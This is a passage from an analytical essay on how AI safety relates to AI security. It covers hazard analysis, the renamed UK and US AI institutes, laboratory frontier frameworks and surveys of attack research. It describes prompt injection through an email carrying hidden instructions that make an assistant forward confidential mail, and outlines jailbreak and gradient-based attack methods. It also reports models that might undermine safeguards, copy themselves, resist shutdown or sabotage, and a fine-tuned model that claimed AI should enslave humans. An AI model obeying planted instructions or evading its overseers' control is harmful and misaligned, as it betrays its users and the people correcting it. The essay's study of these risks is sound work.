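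Neither side gave figures for how many ratings would be enough. The objection shows that a reward model can be useful without withstanding every possible input. But it depends on raters who can recognise a bad answer, which may become harder as models take on work that few people can check.

FAR.AI gave robustness a lower priority because many researchers had already worked on it with only modest success. In 2023 it subjectively estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. "Solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when some of the models involved can be fooled.

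### Threats as a kind of hazard

Safety engineering offers a more practical way to bring attackers into safety work. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to harm health, life, assets or the environment. The risk from a hazard depends on how likely and how severe it is. A threat is an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Since such an event can lead to harm, Khlaaf says a threat can count as a type of hazard, and a safety assessment can often contain a threat model.

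A threat model is a poor substitute for the whole assessment, because it covers what outsiders might do to the system and can miss harm that the system causes without outside interference. Khlaaf recommends that assessors start from the system's operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. They then consider who uses the system, which of its parts could be involved, which groups need protection and which assets are at stake. They record each hazard they find, rate it, propose remedies and rate it again, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

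The table below compares a hazard with a threat. The hazard is shortened from Khlaaf's example of a model that classifies skin cancer. The threat is an illustration that applies the same headings to the email assistant.

| Heading | Hazard: skin cancer classifier | Threat: email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Design of the training | Design of the way the model handles incoming text |
| Description | The training data do not properly represent some groups of patients | The model may treat a stranger's text as an instruction |
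| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin | An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions |
| Part of the system | Training data | Input data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer | The assistant forwards confidential mail |
| Severity | Critical | Critical |
| Frequency | Probable | Depends on what the attacker knows and wants |

A threat model would add detail to the email entry. The attacker could be anyone who has the address, can send almost any text as often as they like, and wants confidential documents. That might lead the assessors to require the user's approval before the assistant sends mail to a new address. They would then rate the threat in the table again.

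Frequency is the difficult part to rate. In Khlaaf's scheme, an "occasional" hazard has a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. The email assistant's one-in-a-million fault falls far below that range, so assessors would call it remote or improbable. That rating would be wrong as soon as an attacker found a message that triggers the fault. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to future research and considers the scoring systems used in security too subjective to solve the problem.

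Assessors could avoid this problem by assuming that an attacker will find the damaging message. They would then judge threats by the worst case and other hazards by expected loss. A safety assessment can include security this way, but assessors still have to reason about attackers differently from other hazards.

Assessing the whole system makes it possible to consider remedies outside the model. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that developers can manage the risk of attack through the design of the surrounding system, an option that surveys of such attacks had mostly overlooked.

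Khlaaf also warns against using security terms loosely. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test how well an organisation detects and responds to it. AI developers have used "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it. This is useful safety work, but it does not measure whether the model can withstand attackers, and readers may think it does.

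### Whether a broader term still directs work

The word "safety" may have a similar problem. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines how its meaning has broadened. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual broadening of harm-related concepts. A concept creeps horizontally when it expands to include new kinds of things, and vertically when it expands to include milder ones. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It spread horizontally to adults at work and to online messages, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

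Fearnley and Habli use a common definition from safety engineering as their baseline, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that the meaning of safety in AI has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include emotional wellbeing.

They list research on adversarial attacks among the ordinary technical topics of AI safety, and they do not include security in their examples of creep. By their baseline, whether an attack belongs to safety depends on what it damages. An attack that makes a self-driving car crash clearly belongs. The theft of private emails fits less easily, because nobody is injured and no equipment is lost. The case for putting all of security inside safety therefore needs a broader idea of harm than engineers traditionally used.

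Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in a broad concept of safety. It encourages people to consider different risks together, including their interactions and trade-offs. It can also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safety" can refer to many kinds of harm, developers have to specify which ones they mean. A safety case for the email assistant would have to address harmful advice and planted instructions separately, and explain any decision to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

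The problems with a broad definition of safety include quarrels among researchers over what counts as safety and a field with too much to do. Fearnley and Habli cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared the situation to asking the US agency for workplace safety to deal with discrimination and layoffs as well. A vague term can also make it unclear who is responsible for a problem and how to test for it, and it allows companies to present general improvements in a model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept may become "operationally meaningless".

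Fearnley and Habli draw on research papers, policy documents and public comments. This evidence shows that people use the word "safety" more broadly, but not that the broader use has diverted money or effort from any particular problem. Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the expansion is good or bad overall, and they ask authors to state which meaning they intend.

The 2021 agenda suggests that a broad term can still guide research if it is divided into specific problems. The word "safety" alone would not help a new researcher choose a project, but a list of twelve problems, each scored for importance, neglect and the prospect of progress, would. Adversarial robustness is a separate entry on that list. A broad safety field would therefore still need something very like a security field within it, with its own experts and tests. Unlike a separate security field, it would set its priorities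 according to harm, and people who worry mainly about catastrophe would rank attacks differently from people who worry about stolen mail.

### Safety as a part of security

It is also possible to argue that safety belongs inside security. An accident is a damaging input that nobody chose, so a system that withstands the worst an adversary can do should withstand accidents too. If every ordinary input is also one that the adversary could supply, then

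$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,L(f,x)\,] \le \max_{x \in A}\, L(f,x)$$

The average loss cannot be greater than the largest loss, so a developer who makes the worst case harmless also makes ordinary use harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that building systems to withstand adversaries may also help them withstand rare accidents. They cite a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham. Anderson came closer to the full claim in his textbook *Security Engineering*, where he defined the subject as building systems that remain dependable despite malice, error or mischance, a definition that includes accidents as well as attacks.

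The inequality is correct, but its condition often doesn't hold. The stranger who writes to the email assistant controls only the incoming mail. The advice to stop taking antidepressants was prompted by the user's remark about a divorce, which the stranger cannot supply. An assistant could resist every possible email from strangers and still give that advice.

The claim also leaves out harm from a system that works as its owner wants. Khlaaf insists that safety has to cover harm that results from a system's purpose, not only from failures to achieve it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention online platforms that maximised clicks and unintentionally left many users addicted and worse off. Better security would not have helped those users, because no attacker had interfered with the platforms.

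## The case for security as protection of nations and AI laboratories

The term "AI security" has three common uses. People who attack and defend models professionally use it for protecting AI systems, including email assistants, against manipulation such as planted instructions or poisoned training data. Ministers rarely use it in this sense. Others use it for work in which AI attacks or defends ordinary computer networks. In national security circles it often means stopping a hostile state from stealing the weights of a leading laboratory's model. Governments usually combine this with the related aim of keeping criminals and terrorists from using any powerful model to make weapons or break into computers.

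Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. A laboratory could guard its weights perfectly while its email assistant forwards a customer's mail to a stranger. An employee with a grudge could copy the weights of a model that resists every planted instruction.

### What a thief could do with a frontier model

The argument for putting nations and laboratories first is that attacks on them can do more damage. A hijacked email assistant can do only what its owner allows. If one message hijacks many users' assistants, many inboxes leak, but the developer can then block the message, retrain the model or switch off its access to mail. The developer can do none of this to a stolen model, and the thief can copy it freely.

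A stolen model's refusals would probably not delay the thief for long. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code. When given unrelated prompts, the model gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. If training on insecure code can change a model that much, a thief should have little trouble deliberately training away its refusals.

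Criminals may not need to steal anything if the public version of a model helps them enough. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, studied this risk in chemistry with the US government centre that evaluates them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the resulting test, DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 leading models tested typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

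A model that scores higher on DualChem may also be more useful to a poisoner, because its answers are more accurate. But the scores don't show that a novice could turn the answers into a weapon, because making one also takes materials, equipment and practice. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, and the models answer them without a jailbreak or any other attack. Qi and colleagues would count training a model to refuse such questions as safety work, while a national security official would call it security.

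The case for guarding weights is weaker where similar models are free to download. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, as NIST noted in its list of publications on AI. Singhal also cites research in which relatively small models reached equivalent outcomes after training on sufficiently specific data. Guarding the weights of a few American models can therefore delay criminals' access to a capability, but is unlikely to prevent it permanently. The delay may still be very useful if defenders use it to fix their systems.

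### The renamed institutes

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the institute would focus on: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

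Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If so, ministers were mostly excluding work that the institute had never made a priority. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other projects, including a competition to find ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

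The same letter warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, a model that escapes its operators' control without outside help is a security problem only if the model itself counts as the adversary. Kyle included this kind of loss of control in the institute's remit without settling whether the model counts as an adversary.

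Some security specialists doubted that the new name would make work on AI risks easier to divide. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, founder of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against sorting problems too neatly into bias and harmful content. He feared people would come to see AI safety as a dispute about censorship. But he thought earlier policy had been largely ineffective, so he did not expect the change to do much harm.

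The institute has since moved. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the technology department, which Kyle had relied on to handle bias, and transfer AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. This description mentions neither security nor crime and would also have suited the institute under its old name.

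In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name without adding "security". It remained within NIST. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the centre's new tasks were mainly about national security. It would test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and examine foreign adversaries' AI systems for backdoors. It would also defend American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, which is more a matter of trade policy than of safety or security.

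Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. The task list partly supports both views, because the testing of dangerous capabilities continued alongside an openly commercial purpose.

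In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly identical to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's work has gone beyond protecting laboratories. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its tests of general ability, of cyber, chemical and biological risks, of Chinese models, and of how well agents withstand new attacks. The centre then made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

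It is less clear how much of this work the public will see. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June 2026 that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) overstates the halt in saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether by November, because NIST's list includes incident-response guidance under the centre's newest name and material on GLM-5.3. A halt that covered only reports on American models would fit both the news stories and the list.

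### Whether the models themselves get less attention

A national security programme can neglect weaknesses in the models themselves. For example, a test of whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent does not measure whether it will follow a stranger's hidden instruction.

Officials have not ignored the problem, since the American centre tests agents and its first listed task is to help improve the security of AI systems. But ABC News put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and this has to cover its work on weapons, foreign models and agents. The centre also had no permanent head in November 2026. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought the connection might bring more money.

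Secrecy makes the neglect harder to correct. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government asks participating developers for access to any model that passes a secret threshold, for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The director of the National Security Agency helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. There are good reasons to keep details of a cyber weapon secret, but classification also keeps the results from companies choosing a product such as an email assistant.

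In the 1990s, governments argued that strong encryption threatened national security because their agencies could not read intercepted messages, and they proposed building in a way for themselves to read them. Criminals and foreign spies could have exploited the same access, so a measure meant to protect the nation would have made its citizens' communications less secure.

### What the laboratories' frameworks protect

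Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework that sets capability thresholds for the company's models and commits it to particular safeguards when a model crosses one. As Singhal describes them, the frameworks cover misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and they also treat the model itself as a possible source of danger. OpenAI's framework includes research on whether a model could undermine its safeguards or copy itself and survive without help. Google DeepMind considers models that might interfere with attempts to direct them or shut them down. Anthropic recommends that the industry require a strong argument that models with moderate autonomy and a capacity for subterfuge will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Security in these frameworks therefore includes keeping control of the model as well as keeping dangerous abilities away from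 criminals.

European rules for the most capable general-purpose models address similar concerns. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate these models, test them with attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, in addition to the cybersecurity duty that Nolte and colleagues identified. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, and its chapter on managing systemic risks, published in July 2025, is titled "Safety and Security". Article 15, by contrast, applies to high-risk systems and separates faults from attacks.

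Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that what the companies call safety is mostly security. In computing, a security policy divides the states a system can be in into authorised and unauthorised ones. Write $P$ for the authorised states and $s_t$ for the system's state at time $t$. The system is secure if

$$s_t \in P \quad \text{for every } t$$

For safety, Singhal uses an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. If harm $i$ has probability $p_i$ and severity $h_i$, a simple version of this condition is

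$$\sum_i p_i h_i \le T$$

The total harm, with each harm weighted by its probability, must not exceed $T$, the most that society will tolerate. The developer chooses the policy $P$, but society is supposed to choose $T$. The policy also tends to cover only the model, while the harms depend on everyone who deploys and uses it. Safety work can stop, at least for a while, once the total falls below $T$, but security work against an attacker who adapts has no comparable point at which it can stop.

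The email assistant's advice to stop taking antidepressants may harm the user, but if the developer's policy permits medical suggestions, the assistant never leaves $P$. Singhal makes a similar point about guns. A gun locked in a safe is secure, but whether people shoot each other depends on laws, training and norms.

The argument is convincing about who makes the decisions. A company chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. Meta's framework, for example, allows work to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable.

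The argument is weaker as a way of classifying the work. If enforcing any boundary that an owner writes down counts as security, a speed limiter on a company's lorries is a security device, even though no adversary is involved. Singhal offers the contrasts as tools for analysing the frameworks, not as fixed borders between fields, and accepts that restricting a model's tools can reduce real harm. Singhal leaves open how well the frameworks work.

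### Risk thresholds in military use

A different objection is that pursuing national security can make AI less secure. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that fear of losing an AI race with China was leading the United States to accept risks in military AI that engineers would reject in other dangerous systems.

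Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr developed early methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let the public's representatives decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide how much risk is acceptable.

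Engineers of critical systems also use numerical targets. Under one common scheme, a protective function at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. A filter that missed 1% of planted instructions would be at the edge of the lowest level, and even that rating would overstate its protection, because an attacker can try again. Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable figures in the companies' frameworks. In these, companies promise, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they do not define the term.

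They also criticise the kind of testing done by the AI Security Institute and the US Department of Defense. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, since there is no general test for a "vehicle". Likewise, a model's score on general tasks is poor evidence that it is fit to help select military targets. This is a sound objection to using such scores to approve a weapon, but it has less force against the British institute's stated purpose of finding out what dangerous things models can do.

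The best evidence for this case concerns the security of the models. Armed forces that adopt commercial models inherit the weaknesses of the commercial supply chain, so someone who tampers with the public product may be able to affect the military one. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

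Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss concern about dangerous capabilities as speculative. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Days later, the US administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The official who announced the tests did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results, so Khlaaf and Myers West's question about thresholds remained unanswered.

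## How research attention shifted, and why attacks came late

In 2022, about one in a hundred language model papers on arXiv, an online repository of research papers, looked closely at security. By 2024 the figure was about one in 26. Both numbers come from *LLLMs*, a 2025 survey by Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, which covers research on the limitations of large language models. The 2022 share was very small for a technology that companies were about to connect to people's inboxes. The later rise looks large or small depending on which of the survey's figures it is compared with.

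### Security's share of the research

Kostikova and colleagues began with about 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Most came from arXiv, and the rest mainly from leading conferences on language processing. They kept the 64,110 papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 keywords, such as "LLM", "prompting" or "jailbreak". They used a language model, Llama 3.1, to rate each abstract from 0 (no mention of language models) to 5 (entirely about their limitations). An abstract that mentions a weakness only to justify a new method gets a 2. The 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher counted as limitations research.

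These ratings seem reliable. People had rated 445 of the papers by hand, and the model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as their ratings matched one another.

For most of their trend analysis, Kostikova and colleagues used a language model to sort papers by topic. The model proposed topics from groups of similar papers, then decided for each topic whether each paper belonged. A paper on jailbreaks that also discusses alignment can therefore count under both security and alignment. The security topic covers attacks and exploits that can manipulate a model. Leaks of private information have their own topic, so work on training data extraction may appear under privacy instead.

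The table shows the percentage of all language-model papers in the arXiv sample that dealt with each of seven limitations. Generalization here means coping with unfamiliar tasks or inputs, and hallucination means inventing facts.

| Limitation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 5.88 | 5.99 | 5.83 | 5.95 |
| Reasoning | 5.15 | 6.43 | 7.09 | 9.09 |
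| Bias and fairness | 3.73 | 4.14 | 4.25 | 4.12 |
| Alignment | 1.87 | 3.78 | 4.51 | 5.23 |
| Hallucination | 1.28 | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Security | 1.04 | 2.74 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Privacy | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

Security's share rose by 163% in 2023, and only hallucination's grew faster. In 2022 there were more than three papers on bias for every one on security, but by 2024 the numbers were almost equal. Security's share rose similarly among the conference papers, from 1.2% in 2022 to 3.5% in 2024.

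Within limitations research, however, security rose only from about 9% of arXiv papers to about 11%. The two results differ because one compares security with all research on language models and the other compares it only with research on their faults. Write $N_{\text{sec}}$ for the number of security papers, $N_{\text{lim}}$ for the number on limitations of any kind, and $N_{\text{all}}$ for the number on language models. Then

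$$\frac{N_{\text{sec}}}{N_{\text{all}}} = \frac{N_{\text{lim}}}{N_{\text{all}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{sec}}}{N_{\text{lim}}}$$

In early 2022, about 10% of language-model papers concerned limitations, and about 9% of those concerned security, so security papers made up about 0.9% of the total. By early 2025, about a third of papers concerned limitations and about 11% of those concerned security, or about 3.6% of the total. Both results are close to the values in the table. The share of papers on limitations more than tripled, while the share of those that concerned security grew by about a fifth, so security gained mostly because researchers were writing more about limitations in general.

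The 163% figure is the better measure of how much security research there was. But it doesn't show that researchers came to prefer security to other problems, and the rise from 9% to 11% suggests that few of them did. In this narrower comparison, bias fell from a peak near 25% of limitations papers to about 13%, and generalization fell from about 35% to 20%, while privacy stayed flat. Researchers kept studying bias, and its share of all language-model papers barely changed after 2023, but other subjects grew faster.

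A rise of two percentage points is also small enough to depend on the method. Kostikova and colleagues sorted the papers a second time with a technique that assigns each paper to at most one topic. Security's share rose again, but this time the trend was not statistically significant. Two experts who sorted a sample of the arXiv papers by hand agreed only moderately with either method. Before the spring of 2023, most topics had fewer than a hundred arXiv papers per quarter, so a few extra papers could noticeably change a topic's share.

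### What the survey leaves out

Authors who post a paper to arXiv choose a main category and can add others. Kostikova and colleagues collected papers from four categories: language, machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision. They did not search the cryptography and security category, so their survey misses papers listed only there. It does include papers on attacks that were also listed under one of the four categories. Among the limitations papers with security as their main category, 58% dealt with security risks.

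The table therefore probably understates the amount of security research, although the survey does not show by how much. The growth is also uncertain. If security specialists had always written about language models but began adding a second category in 2023, when the subject became fashionable, their papers would look like new research even though only the labels had changed.

Security conferences are missing as well. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of flaws in research methods, examined 72 papers on language models from venues that included two leading security conferences, ACM CCS and USENIX Security. About a third concerned the security of the models themselves, while nearly half used models for other security work, such as finding and repairing flaws in ordinary software. Adding these conferences to a survey would bring in more research on attacks, but counting every paper that mentions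 both "security" and "language model" would also include many unrelated to protecting applications such as an email assistant.

Older counts don't separate security from safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 30,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or about 2% of all AI research. One prominent group of these papers concerned data poisoning. CSET likewise describes safety research as work on unintended behaviour, but includes defences against deliberate attacks under robustness. By contrast, *AI safety* (2020), a statistical review of publications up to 2019, searched eleven areas, including robustness and privacy but not security. None of these sources shows how much security research existed before 2020.

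### Which attacks researchers chose

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) examined 932 papers from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026. Jailbreaks appeared in 712 of them and prompt injection in 192. Only 55 covered the disclosure of information, and 49 covered attacks that slow a system down or stop it working. Some papers may be counted in more than one category.

So about three quarters of the papers discussed an attack in which the user is the attacker, and about a fifth discussed one that threatens the owner of the email assistant. This has begun to change. Ways to get round a model's safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that take over a system or its tools grew from 5% to 16%.

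Iyer and colleagues, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, took their sample of papers from a database whose inclusion criteria are unpublished, and they left out attacks on training. The proportions are therefore rough, but jailbreaks lead by so much that a different sample would probably give the same order.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 422 were mainly about red teaming and 127 about adversarial robustness, together about a quarter. Only 28 were mainly about deceptive models, keeping control of models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

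The researchers who published at these conferences wrote far more about attacks than about the catastrophes that feature in the field's public debates, which eases the worry that a safety field would rank attacks below catastrophes. However, Silva's definitions affect this result. Silva counts attacks on large language models, including attempts to extract their training data, as safety research, but counts robustness in image classifiers as reliability. The ten conferences also exclude the main security conferences.

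ETO's data also show rapid growth. Its Map of Science groups papers that often cite one another and have similar titles and abstracts. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* covers the eight groups that concern both subjects, contain at least 1,000 articles from the past five years, and have grown faster than 90% of all groups. The fastest-growing, "Security and Safety of Language Models", has outgrown 99.97% of groups across all fields of science. Such a rating is easier to reach when a subject starts with almost no papers, so it is consistent with both the early neglect and the later rush.

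Security went from a minor subject in language-model research in 2022 to a common one by 2024. Jailbreaks received much more of the new attention than prompt injection.

### Explanations for the delay

One common explanation is that researchers worked on accuracy because leaderboards rewarded it. The tests that developers used give this some support. In November 2022 a group at Stanford released HELM, a benchmark meant to assess language models on more than accuracy. Its seven main metrics were accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The robustness tests used changes such as the misspellings ordinary users often make. Separate tests covered disinformation and whether models reproduced copyrighted text. Even this unusually broad benchmark did not measure how well a model withstands planted instructions.

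Leaderboards can't be the whole explanation, though. Ranking models by accuracy gives researchers no more reason to study bias than security, yet in 2022 they wrote more than three times as many papers on bias as on security. They also turned to attacks without waiting for benchmarks. Security's share of research grew most in 2023, before three of the main benchmarks for attacks on language models (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) came out in 2024.

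A better explanation for the gap between bias and security is that the many researchers who studied attacks were busy with images. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and their lead was largest in 2021, when large language models already existed but few people outside research used them.

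In Zhang's sample, computer vision conferences favoured attack papers most strongly. CVPR, one of the largest, had 4.6 attack papers for each defence paper, whereas NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, had slightly more papers on defence. This shows that vision researchers favoured attacks, but not that most attack papers were about images. The surveys in Zhang's second comparison are more direct evidence of that. All five on adversarial examples concern vision, and all four on language models date from 2024 or later. Zhang chose these surveys by hand, so they illustrate the focus on images but don't measure it. DARPA also planned its GARD programme around images.

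Images were popular partly because they are easy to attack mathematically. A digital image is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can change each one very slightly. Write $x_i$ for the numbers, $\delta_i$ for the changes, and $L$ for the loss, which is high when a classifier gets the image wrong. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

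The derivative $\partial L / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one number increases, and standard software computes all of these derivatives together. If the attacker may change no number by more than $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move each one by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The total increase is then about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

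A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 150,528 numbers. An attacker can change each number by an amount too small to see, and together the changes can make a classifier label a cat as a dog.

Text does not allow this. An attacker can replace the word "invoice" with another word, but there is no word that lies one per cent of the way between them. Trying every possibility is hopeless as well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different passages 20 tokens long is

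$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

In 2023 researchers published GCG, a method that gets around the difficulty by using derivatives to pick promising replacements and then testing them. Iyer and colleagues found it in 376 of the 932 papers they examined, under 29 different names.

The difficulty of searching text helps explain why specialists in image attacks did not move to language sooner. It does not explain well why attacks in general came late, because many of them need no search. Of the 507 kinds of attack in the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues, 232 work by giving the model competing instructions or by persuading or deceiving it. A person can write many of these by hand without knowing calculus. The hidden text in the vendor's email is one such attack, and mathematical difficulty did not prevent researchers from studying it earlier.

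Some people in industry doubted that real attackers would use such methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued that research had drifted away from practice. They examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial machine-learning detector and found that the attackers had used simple tricks, such as altering a company's logo, where a researcher might have run an elaborate mathematical search. A security manager with a limited budget could reasonably have concluded that attacks on machine learning were an academic concern.

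That conclusion was confused. The phishing pages showed that criminals use the simplest method that works, but the pages had still defeated the detector, and prompt injection is also simple. The scarcity of known attackers does not explain the timing either, because research on attacks took off in 2023, when there was still little sign of criminals using them against language models. Barracuda's report of phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants came three years later.

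Companies were also badly prepared. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. Most security teams had learned to protect networks and ordinary software. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release and covered all kinds of machine learning, so they are evidence of early preparedness, not of how prepared companies are today.

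A shortage of tools and staff would explain why companies were slow to protect their products. It explains less well why there were few papers, because university researchers wrote many of them and didn't need a company's security team to do so. Zhang adds that published research is a poor guide to what companies do, because they often keep their defences secret while outsiders publish the attacks. Some early protections may therefore have existed without appearing in the counts.

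Research attention seems to have followed the products that companies released. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 best fits the timing of the shift, since security's share of language-model research rose most in the following year. Kostikova and colleagues also found that the shares of most topics, which had fluctuated from quarter to quarter, settled into steadier trends around the spring of 2023. Later, as companies gave models access to tools, attacks that hijack tools took up a growing share of the literature.

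Researchers may have turned to attacks only after chatbots became public partly because a chatbot with millions of users is a more worthwhile target than a model in a laboratory, and is easier to test. The incentive to publish may also matter. Zhang points out that an attack paper needs to show only one failure, so each newly released model offers researchers another chance to publish. A defence has to hold up against many attacks, including ones its designers did not expect. The incentive to publish would explain a rush of attack papers after a release better than the quiet before it.

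But research on hallucination, which involves no attacker, grew even faster in 2023, so deployment did not draw attention to security in particular. Wide use probably drew attention to any fault that users could see, such as jailbreaks. A victim of prompt injection may never find out that their assistant has forwarded their mail. This may be one reason why jailbreaks received so much more attention than prompt injection, although none of the counts tests this explanation.

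Carlini and colleagues had extracted training text from a language model by 2021, well before ChatGPT. The delay therefore had more to do with how few other researchers thought such attacks worth following up than with a lack of examples.

### Whether the researchers worked apart

Attention to security might also have come late because the people who knew about attackers rarely met the people who worked on AI safety. Qi and colleagues mention a 2021 workshop whose organisers called for the two communities to collaborate. That call suggests a gap between them, and one way to measure it is to look at who writes papers with whom.

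Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network, 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

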